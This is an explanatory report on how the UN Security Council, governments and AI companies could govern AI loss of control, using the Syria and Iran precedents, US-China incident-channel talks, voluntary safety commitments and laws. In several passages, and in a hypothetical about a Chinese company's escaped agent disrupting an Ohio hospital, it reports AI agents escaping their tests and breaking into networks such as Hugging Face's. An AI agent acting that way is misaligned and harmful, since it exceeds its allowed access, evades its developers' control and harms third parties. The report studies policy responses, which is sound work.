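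On 20 July 2015, the Council endorsed the Iran nuclear agreement in resolution 2231 and urged its full implementation. This wording did not make Iran's enrichment limits legally binding, and it did not clearly oblige the other parties to keep their promises. When President Donald Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, governments disagreed over whether the United States had breached the resolution.

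Other paragraphs were binding. Under Article 41 of the Charter, the Council decided to end its earlier sanctions on Iran once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. The IAEA reported this in January 2016. The Council replaced the sanctions with temporary restrictions that all states had to follow. For example, a state needed the Council's approval to sell Iran heavy weapons or certain nuclear goods. The Council had previously ordered Iran not to work on ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads, but now it only called upon Iran not to. Iran continued to test missiles and denied that it was breaking any obligation.

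The sanctions could also return without a vote in favour of restoring them. Diplomats called this procedure "snapback", and it had three steps:

1. A participant in the agreement would notify the Council of what it considered "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council would vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions would come back into force.

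A veto can normally block sanctions, but Russia and China could not use one to protect Iran because it would have blocked the resolution needed to keep sanctions from returning. They accepted this arrangement in 2015 as part of a bargain that also ended the existing sanctions.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020. Almost all the other Council members replied that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the agreement, and they treated its notice as having no effect. By then Iran had begun to exceed the agreement's limits, and it later enriched uranium to 60 per cent.

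Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The three European governments and the United States hold that the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

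Iran, Russia and China rejected this, arguing that the Europeans had not kept their side of the agreement or followed its dispute procedure, so their notice was invalid. On 18 October 2025, the date resolution 2231 was originally due to end, the three governments told the UN that it had expired. When the Council met on the subject that December, Russia and China objected that there was no longer a legal basis for the meeting.

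Snapback prevented a veto, but governments can still disagree about whether it was used properly, and no court automatically settles the dispute. France can therefore regard a shipment of missile parts to Iran as a breach of a Council decision, while Russia regards the same shipment as lawful.

### How endorsement works

In both cases, the most influential powers settled the main terms first. Technical bodies then did work that diplomats could not do. The OPCW wrote Syria's detailed timetable, while the IAEA checked the limits that the parties had written for Iran. Finally, the Council chose which terms to make binding and on whom. It made almost all of Syria's disarmament binding, but for Iran mainly the sanctions and the procedure for restoring them.

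The country that had to meet the obligations in each deal had also agreed to its core terms, though under heavy pressure. This made endorsement easier to accept than a resolution like 1540, where the Council itself wrote the duties. An AI deal between the United States and China would have the same advantage as long as it bound only those two governments.

### What the United States and China have agreed

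The U.S. and Chinese governments had already tried to discuss AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese officials treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

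US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. The two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Bessent also wanted to discuss protocols for AI agents that escape control and for non-state actors, now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

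Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements that followed, which largely match:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
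| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". The White House claimed the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China's foreign ministry was more cautious, saying it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A resolution would need one definition. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, and that definition would exclude every agent that has caused an incident so far.

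According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments had promised to build a channel but had not published rules for using it. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At that point the Council could have endorsed only their intention to build it.

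### Did the November exchange take place?

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Bessent later told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included this agreement in a written statement after the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions a plan to develop the wider relationship, and that the White House had not yet published its own account when the article was written. An oral understanding that only one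 side has described would be a poor basis for a resolution.

It is less clear whether officials held the more detailed exchange that the September statements promised. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November. Public accounts up to 4 December do not establish that it took place or that the protocol for the incident channel was finished.

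The slow progress is unsurprising. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

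### A worked example: warning another country about an escaped agent

Suppose a company in China is testing AI agents, and one escapes and breaks into an Ohio hospital's computer network. The staff have to cancel operations. The American government can see that the attack comes from China, but not whether anyone ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warned that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

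#### The two governments settle the terms

A useful agreement would first have to define what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, suggested to VOA that an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. The Ohio case would meet either test, while the intrusion that Australia disclosed would meet a test like Triolo's but perhaps not Chan's.

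The lower threshold seems better for safety because a warning is most useful before the damage becomes serious. But it would produce many more alerts, and officials might start ignoring them. The two governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging routine warnings and senior officials handling serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

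The agreement would also need a deadline. If it gave a government 24 hours from the start of an attack, the deadline might pass before the government knew anything, given how long OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Counting from discovery would be fairer, but a company could then postpone the deadline by not looking. The agreement should therefore require developers to keep records of what their agents do and check them promptly.

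Before any of this could work, each government would need its own law requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, as Triolo told VOA. In the example, the Chinese company would report to a Chinese authority, which would tell its American counterpart what the agent had reached, which internet addresses it was using and how to shut it out. The warning could leave out the model's design and the company's other secrets.

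#### A technical body adds the details

The Council could rely on organisations with inspectors and decades of experience for Syria and Iran, but no equivalent exists for frontier AI. The two governments could ask their national testing institutes to write a severity scale and a standard alert form, and attach both to the agreement. These documents would be enough for notification, because the state that receives a warning can check its own networks, but not for a promise about how companies train models, which outsiders cannot observe as easily.

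#### The Council gives it legal force

The two governments would then bring a draft resolution to the Council. They would have several options, which differ mainly in whom they bind:

| What the Council could write | Who would have a new legal duty | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| It "endorses" the agreement and "urges" its implementation | Nobody | Iran's enrichment limits |
| It "decides" that the United States and China shall carry out the agreement | The United States and China | Syria's duty to follow the OPCW decision |
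| It "decides" that all states shall warn any country that an escaped agent has reached | Every UN member | The ban on procuring chemical weapons from Syria |

The first option would still have some value, because other governments could cite the agreement as an accepted standard. But either government could abandon it without breaching the resolution.

Under the second option, a later American president could leave the bilateral agreement but would still have to obey the Council's order. Removing the order would take a new resolution, which China could veto. China would be bound in the same way, because the United States could also veto. This would make the agreement much more durable than the Iran deal was in 2018, but it is also the main reason both governments might refuse. They could reduce the risk of being locked in by having the order expire after three years unless the Council renewed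 it.

The third option would help countries such as Australia. Under a bilateral agreement, the United States would have to tell China about an agent in a Chinese network but would not have to tell Australia about an agent in an Australian one. A general duty would also cover developers outside the two leading countries. For example, France would have to pass on a warning if a French company's agent entered a network in Brazil.

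Breaches would be harder to deal with. Snapback worked because there were old Council sanctions to restore, and there are none against the United States or China. Neither country would be likely to accept an automatic penalty against itself, and either could veto one proposed later. A government that received no warning could ask for a Council meeting and present its evidence, but in practice the penalty would mostly be that it stopped sharing its own warnings.

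### What other states might object to

Countries that had no part in the negotiations could complain that the two AI powers were making rules for everyone else. Pakistan made a similar complaint in 2004 about resolution 1540. The complaint would be weak against a resolution that bound only the United States and China, but much stronger against one that bound all countries. The sponsors could answer it by consulting other governments before finishing the text, as the sponsors of resolution 1540 eventually did.

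Poorer countries might object to the cost, because a government with no AI developers would rarely have anything to report but would still need an office where someone could receive a warning at night and know which hospital or power company to call. The duty to send warnings could therefore apply to all states, while richer countries helped the others act on the warnings they received. Without that help, the countries with the weakest computer security would benefit least.

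Others may fear that warnings would expose security weaknesses or secret operations. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Russia would probably insist on an exception for military and intelligence systems, and other governments with cyber forces might quietly support it. A government could then hide almost any embarrassing incident by calling it military. A narrower rule could let governments withhold an agent's source and purpose but still require them to tell the affected country how to stop it.

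Some governments that want stronger rules might object that the agreement requires too little. They could worry that Washington and Beijing would cite an endorsed hotline as evidence that they had already dealt with the problem. The objection is reasonable, since notification begins only after a company has lost control of its system, but it is a better reason to add to the agreement than to vote against it. A national law requiring companies to report escaped agents would also give governments better evidence of how often safeguards fail.

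## What part can AI companies play, and how could they be bound?

Any system of warnings between governments would depend on AI developers, since they are usually the first to have evidence that an agent has escaped. Their main promises to governments about testing and safety are in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. All three are voluntary, so governments that want to hold companies to them have to use other means, such as their own laws, control over exports and markets, or Security Council sanctions.

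### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, before the next AI summit in February 2025.

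The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Anthropic, for example, set one at the point where a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds, according to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

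The other promises were looser. Companies would assess risks before releasing a model, but would do so before and during training only "as appropriate". They would also consider outside evaluators' findings only as appropriate. They would explain "how, if at all" outsiders were involved in checking them, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders were involved. The signatories promised only to work toward sharing information about incidents.

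METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025. Its list of the others, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories had also missed the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The commitments gave governments no way to compel the companies to comply.

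The published frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low marks.

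These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. But some signatories also score poorly in broader assessments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, two of which, xAI and Mistral, had signed the Seoul commitments.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of other technology companies, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

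The signatories agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team confirms that these controls work.
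3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The promise of an outside auditor is firmer than anything in the Seoul text, because the words "as appropriate" do not qualify it. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. The auditor has to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that controls that were weak by design were working. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, similarly said that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary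 artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

Companies also promised to identify and resolve problems promptly, but the published extracts do not require them to tell anyone else about those problems. If another swarm of agents broke into a company's servers, the agents' developer could keep this promise by repairing its test environment, without warning the victim.

The accord sets no consequences for a breach. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the industry. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

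### The Paris Declaration

The heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the declaration on 9 November. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that have signed all three texts.

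The most demanding passage of the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Those authorities would oversee compliance, with independent outside evaluation. The commitment is only as strong as the national standards, so in a country that has none, there is nothing to comply with. The text also does not specify which country's authority is competent. OpenAI could argue that only American standards apply to the models it trains in the United States, whose government did not sign.

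Developers separately promised to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets them keep their current practices. Anthropic had already decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, which Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* describes as a first for a major model. The declaration does not clearly prevent Anthropic from withholding another model from such testing.

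Developers' promise to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, is more useful against loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test at OpenAI, so a rule that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered them.

The signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and promptly sharing information about serious ones, but they agreed only to explore whether a new reporting mechanism would help. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, which would let a country without its own laboratory compare models.

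| | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies, later 20 | Trump and six companies | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Testing | Assess risks before release, and during training "as appropriate" | Monitor models during training and deployment | Follow standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Outside evaluation | Consider the results as appropriate | Work with an independent auditor | Support independent evaluators where appropriate |
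| Incident reports | Work toward sharing information | Find and fix problems | Strengthen existing reporting and explore a new mechanism |
| Who checks | Mainly the company itself | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | National authorities and outside evaluators |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

None of the texts would give Australia a right to be notified by OpenAI if an agent entered an Australian government network. They could still help someone draft a binding rule, because a company that has publicly accepted outside audits and monitoring during training will find it harder to argue that either is impossible.

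### What companies can do without a vote

AI companies have more influence on international decisions than their legal position gives them. Their executives can brief the Security Council, as they did in September 2026, and the companies can give governments evidence that nobody else has, such as test results and records of what an escaped agent did.

AI companies can also write technical standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has published reports on how to carry out the Seoul commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that the forum's members did better than other companies at keeping an earlier set of promises to the White House. But the forum may not have improved their behaviour, since companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join. The signatories of the White House Accord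 have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Governments that lack their own specialists may later borrow these standards because they have no better alternative.

Less visibly, leading developers have lobbied the European Union for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that in 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. Governments should be careful about relying on such support. Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*.

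Finally, a company can agree to outside evaluation without waiting for a treaty. It could sign a contract giving a foreign testing institute access to each new model for a month before release. A court could enforce the contract, but only against a company that had chosen to sign it.

### What companies cannot do

A company cannot submit a draft resolution or vote in the Security Council or the General Assembly. It also cannot become a party to a UN treaty, because treaties are agreements between states or international organisations.

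The International Court of Justice applied this distinction to an oil company in 1952. Britain had taken a dispute about the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to the Council of the League of Nations, and in 1933 the company and Iran signed a new concession. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also a kind of treaty between the two governments. The Court ruled that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. A safety agreement between OpenAI and France would also be a contract, even if the two negotiated it at the UN.

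Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. To complain there about OpenAI, Australia would have to bring a case against the United States, and the case could proceed only if the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s.

Deep-sea mining is a partial exception to the rule that international duties apply to companies only through states. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore the international seabed signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and a special chamber of judges can hear disputes between them. The company also needs a state to sponsor it. States could create a similar system for AI, but they would first have to agree on a treaty. The Authority also controls access to the seabed, which mining companies need, whereas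 a developer can train an AI model without permission from any international body.

### National laws that bind developers

States usually bind developers to an international duty by putting it into their own law. The European Union's AI Act was not written to carry out a Security Council decision, but it shows what such a law can contain. Huijts explains in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate their models, test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The rules apply to models on the European market wherever the developer is based.

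However, Huijts finds a serious gap in the Act, which generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before a product reaches the market. It might not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A state that copied the Act to carry out a Council decision on loss of control would need to add duties that begin during training.

California's simpler method is to turn a company's own promises into law. Its SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Seoul commitments included a similar document but no penalty. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a company wrote only that it "may consider" a pause, a prosecutor could hardly prove a violation, and the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to make more promises that vague. A law based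 on company frameworks therefore needs to set minimum contents for them. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires measurable levels of risk, among other things.

### A state's duty to prevent serious harm

International law generally does not treat a private company's conduct as the conduct of its home state. If an OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian network, the United States is not legally responsible for the break-in itself unless its government directed the company or later adopted the act as its own. It may still have breached a separate duty to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries.

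The classic case concerned a private smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's emissions. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice stated the broader principle that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

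This is a duty of care, so a state does not break it every time something goes wrong. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court said that a state must adopt appropriate rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. For AI, that could mean requiring developers to contain their agents and sending inspectors to look at the test environments.

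Australia would struggle to win a case about the intrusion it suffered in June 2026. It would need to show that the American government knew or should have known of the danger, and that its failure to act led to serious harm. Washington could plausibly have claimed ignorance in June, but since the reports on Hugging Face it would be much harder to claim that nobody foresaw another escape. The harm requirement is also an obstacle, because the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, limited its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm to harm caused by "physical consequences". An agent that disabled hospital equipment might meet that condition, but one that read a database of health statistics probably would not.

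Governments also disagree about how far the duty applies online. In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts listed a similar rule about cyberattacks among its voluntary norms. A Council resolution could settle some of this doubt by specifying what reasonable care requires of a state that hosts developers, such as tests before release and a deadline for warning other countries. Until then, the duty is most useful as a basis for diplomatic complaints.

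### Export rules and access to markets

A government can act quickly against a developer when it controls what the company may export. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reports. Later that month, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

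Anthropic did not believe the restrictions were warranted. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but criticised the measure as "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. The episode shows that a developer's home government already has strong powers over it, but using them case by case left other countries out of the decision and gave companies no published standard for avoiding further restrictions. A Council resolution could require states to apply their export controls to models that failed an agreed test.

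Countries without major developers can control access to their markets instead. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members do this together. Companies that wanted to sell in their combined markets would have to test models before deployment and accept independent audits. In *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, Gabriela Ramos also sees market access as a source of leverage.

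Suppose a large American developer refused to let outsiders audit its next model. If only South Africa barred the model, the company could easily give up those sales, and South African businesses would lose a useful product. If India, Japan, Brazil and the EU barred it at the same time, the company would lose hundreds of millions of potential users to competitors that had accepted an audit, and it might well decide that the audit was cheaper. These governments would not need the United States to agree, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their decision.

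The plan could fail in several ways. A coalition member might give the company an exemption in return for a new data centre. The American government would probably treat the rule as an attack on its industry and threaten tariffs. World trade rules allow countries to restrict services to protect life or public order, but not as a disguised way to favour domestic firms, so the coalition would have to hold Mistral to the same test as OpenAI. The plan would also have little effect on models that a company used only internally or whose weights anyone could download, so it would leave part of the loss-of-control problem unaddressed. It could still make products safer sooner than a Council resolution could.

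### Sanctions lists that name companies

The Security Council can also act against a company by name. In July 2013, Panama stopped a North Korean ship and found Cuban weapons, including two fighter jets, under sacks of sugar. A year later, the Council's sanctions committee on North Korea listed the ship's operator, Ocean Maritime Management. The listing worked through states, which all had to freeze the company's assets and stop people from providing it with funds.

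An asset freeze could be devastating for an AI developer, which needs to rent or run many computers. Since 2008, the Council's resolutions on Al-Qaida have made clear that their asset freeze covers resources used for internet hosting. Under a similar freeze, cloud providers would have to stop serving a listed developer, and customers could not pay it.

The Council would first have to decide what conduct justified listing. It could already list a company that knowingly supplied AI services to Al-Qaida or Islamic State, because supporting either group is a ground for listing. Careless testing is not a ground under any existing list. Sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so the United States could block the listing of OpenAI, and China could block that of DeepSeek. Listing is therefore realistic mainly for a company that helps terrorists or evades sanctions, and that no Council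 member wants to protect.

A listed company would also need a fair way to challenge the evidence against it. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of a Saudi businessman and a foundation on the Security Council's Al-Qaida list, because neither had been able to see and answer the case against them. The Security Council created an ombudsperson for that list the following year. Evidence against an AI developer might consist of secret test results about weapons, which would make a fair hearing even harder to arrange.

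### Who should write the rules?

The argument for giving companies a large role is that they understand their systems best. Regulators working without them could easily require a test that a dangerous model would pass, or one that would be useless for the next model. Rugaber and colleagues report that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the White House Accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

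Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, accept that companies should take part, but argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that companies "should not set the terms on which humanity is governed". Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, is more suspicious. In *Slippery slop*, she recalls that Meta began governing itself around 2018, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Social media is a different product, but an AI company would have the same commercial reason to hide evidence of harm.

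The companies' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let them decide. A law can compel a developer to hand over test results, give inspectors access and explain how a model works, as the EU's rules already do in part. Officials can use that knowledge to set a standard the company would not have chosen. Governments would need to employ enough of their own specialists to notice when a company's explanation was self-serving.

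Company-written rules could also harm competition. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from American antitrust law so that rival developers can coordinate on safety. According to Mondaq, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned of "moat digging", or rules that keep smaller rivals out. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on safety standards may comply with European competition law if they do not stop new companies from entering the market. Governments could avoid much of the problem by setting the rules themselves and applying them to every developer.

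Other critics want governments to enforce the laws they already have before writing new ones. When European leaders called for stronger international controls on AI in September 2026, the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch criticised their call as too hesitant. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that the real danger was losing control of the companies, not of the technology, according to cash.ch. He said a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already use European AI rules and laws against computer attacks. He thought irresponsible conduct would end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

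Existing law may be harder to use than this suggests. The main American hacking law punishes intentional or knowing intrusion, so a developer could argue that it did not know what its agents would do, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains. Civil lawsuits are more promising. California no longer lets defendants avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. DT Next's *Product liability* also raises the possibility of strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it could not have foreseen it, as a tiger's owner does when the animal bites a neighbour.

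Spielkamp's point about delay applies mainly to treaties, because the Security Council took only weeks to adopt resolution 1373 and months to adopt resolution 1540. Liability also works best when there is an identifiable victim and a company that can afford to pay. It suits an intrusion into a hospital's network much better than an engineered pandemic, which could do far more damage than any developer could compensate for. But governments can prosecute now while negotiating for later. Court cases could help the negotiators, because judges can order a developer to disclose how it contained its agents. Diplomats currently learn this mostly from what the companies decide to publish.

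## How have industry and club standards entered Council resolutions before?

The Security Council does not employ specialists in banking, diamonds or explosives, so when it has needed rules for such industries, it has mostly relied on standards written by others. It did this for conflict diamonds in 2003, terrorist finance in 2005 and Congolese minerals in 2010. No standard existed for plastic explosives in 1989, so the Council urged the UN's civil aviation agency to produce one.

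### Banks and terrorist finance

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is a club of governments outside the UN. It began with 16 members, according to a reference entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university. In April 1990 it issued Forty Recommendations on what governments should require of their banks, including checking who their customers are, keeping records of transactions, and reporting suspicious ones to the authorities.

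The FATF took on terrorist finance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *When the FATF comes calling* (2024). It published eight Special Recommendations that October and added a ninth in 2004. Resolution 1373 had just ordered every state to freeze terrorists' assets, but it did not explain how a bank might notice that a customer was raising money for an attack. The new recommendations supplied some of that detail, for example by requiring banks to send the payer's name with a wire transfer.

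The Council took up these standards on 29 July 2005, when it voted unanimously to renew its sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban. The vote was routine, because the sanctions monitoring team's mandate was about to run out.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1617* (2005) contains both an order and a recommendation. In paragraph 1, the Council "decides" that all states shall freeze the assets of people and companies on its sanctions list. In paragraph 7, it only "strongly urges" them to implement the FATF's standards, so those standards remained voluntary even though the whole resolution is under Chapter VII.

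China voted for the resolution although it was only an observer at the FATF and did not become a member until 2007. The FATF welcomed the resolution at its next plenary meeting, according to Agence Europe (2005). But the Council never went further than urging states to apply the standards. In resolution 2462 of 2019 it again "strongly urges" them to do so, although more than 200 countries and territories are now affiliated with the FATF or its regional bodies.

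The club did much of the enforcing itself, mainly through mutual evaluation. Specialists from several countries read another country's laws, interview its officials and bankers, and publish a rating for each recommendation. A country that does badly and fails to improve may end up on a public list. According to EPFL's entry, banks moved business away from blacklisted countries, whose companies and politicians then pressed their governments to comply. Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed hundreds of offshore banks, abolished them before the FATF removed it from the list in October 2005.

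Banks had to hire compliance staff and turn away customers they could not identify, because their regulators could fine them and foreign banks could stop handling their payments. Some banks overreacted and closed the accounts of money-transfer companies, which made it harder for Somalis abroad to support their families.

The pressure is also much stronger on small countries than on large ones. In 2016, evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. The FATF did not list it, and it is hard to imagine the world's banks moving their business out of New York if it had.

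### Conflict diamonds

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling diamonds. The Council responded with embargoes under Chapter VII. Resolution 1173 of June 1998 banned imports of Angolan diamonds without a government certificate of origin. Resolution 1306 of July 2000 banned imports of all rough diamonds from Sierra Leone until its government had a working certificate system, after which certified stones were exempt. UN News' *Security Council votes to continue ban on rough diamonds from Sierra Leone* (2002) reports that the Council saw signs of success because the government was handling more of the diamonds.

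These embargoes were binding on every state, but smugglers could carry diamonds across a border and sell them as the produce of a neighbouring country. Closing that gap would take a system that covered the whole trade. Campaign groups, notably Global Witness, were also telling customers that their engagement rings might have funded a war, which alarmed an industry that marketed diamonds as symbols of love.

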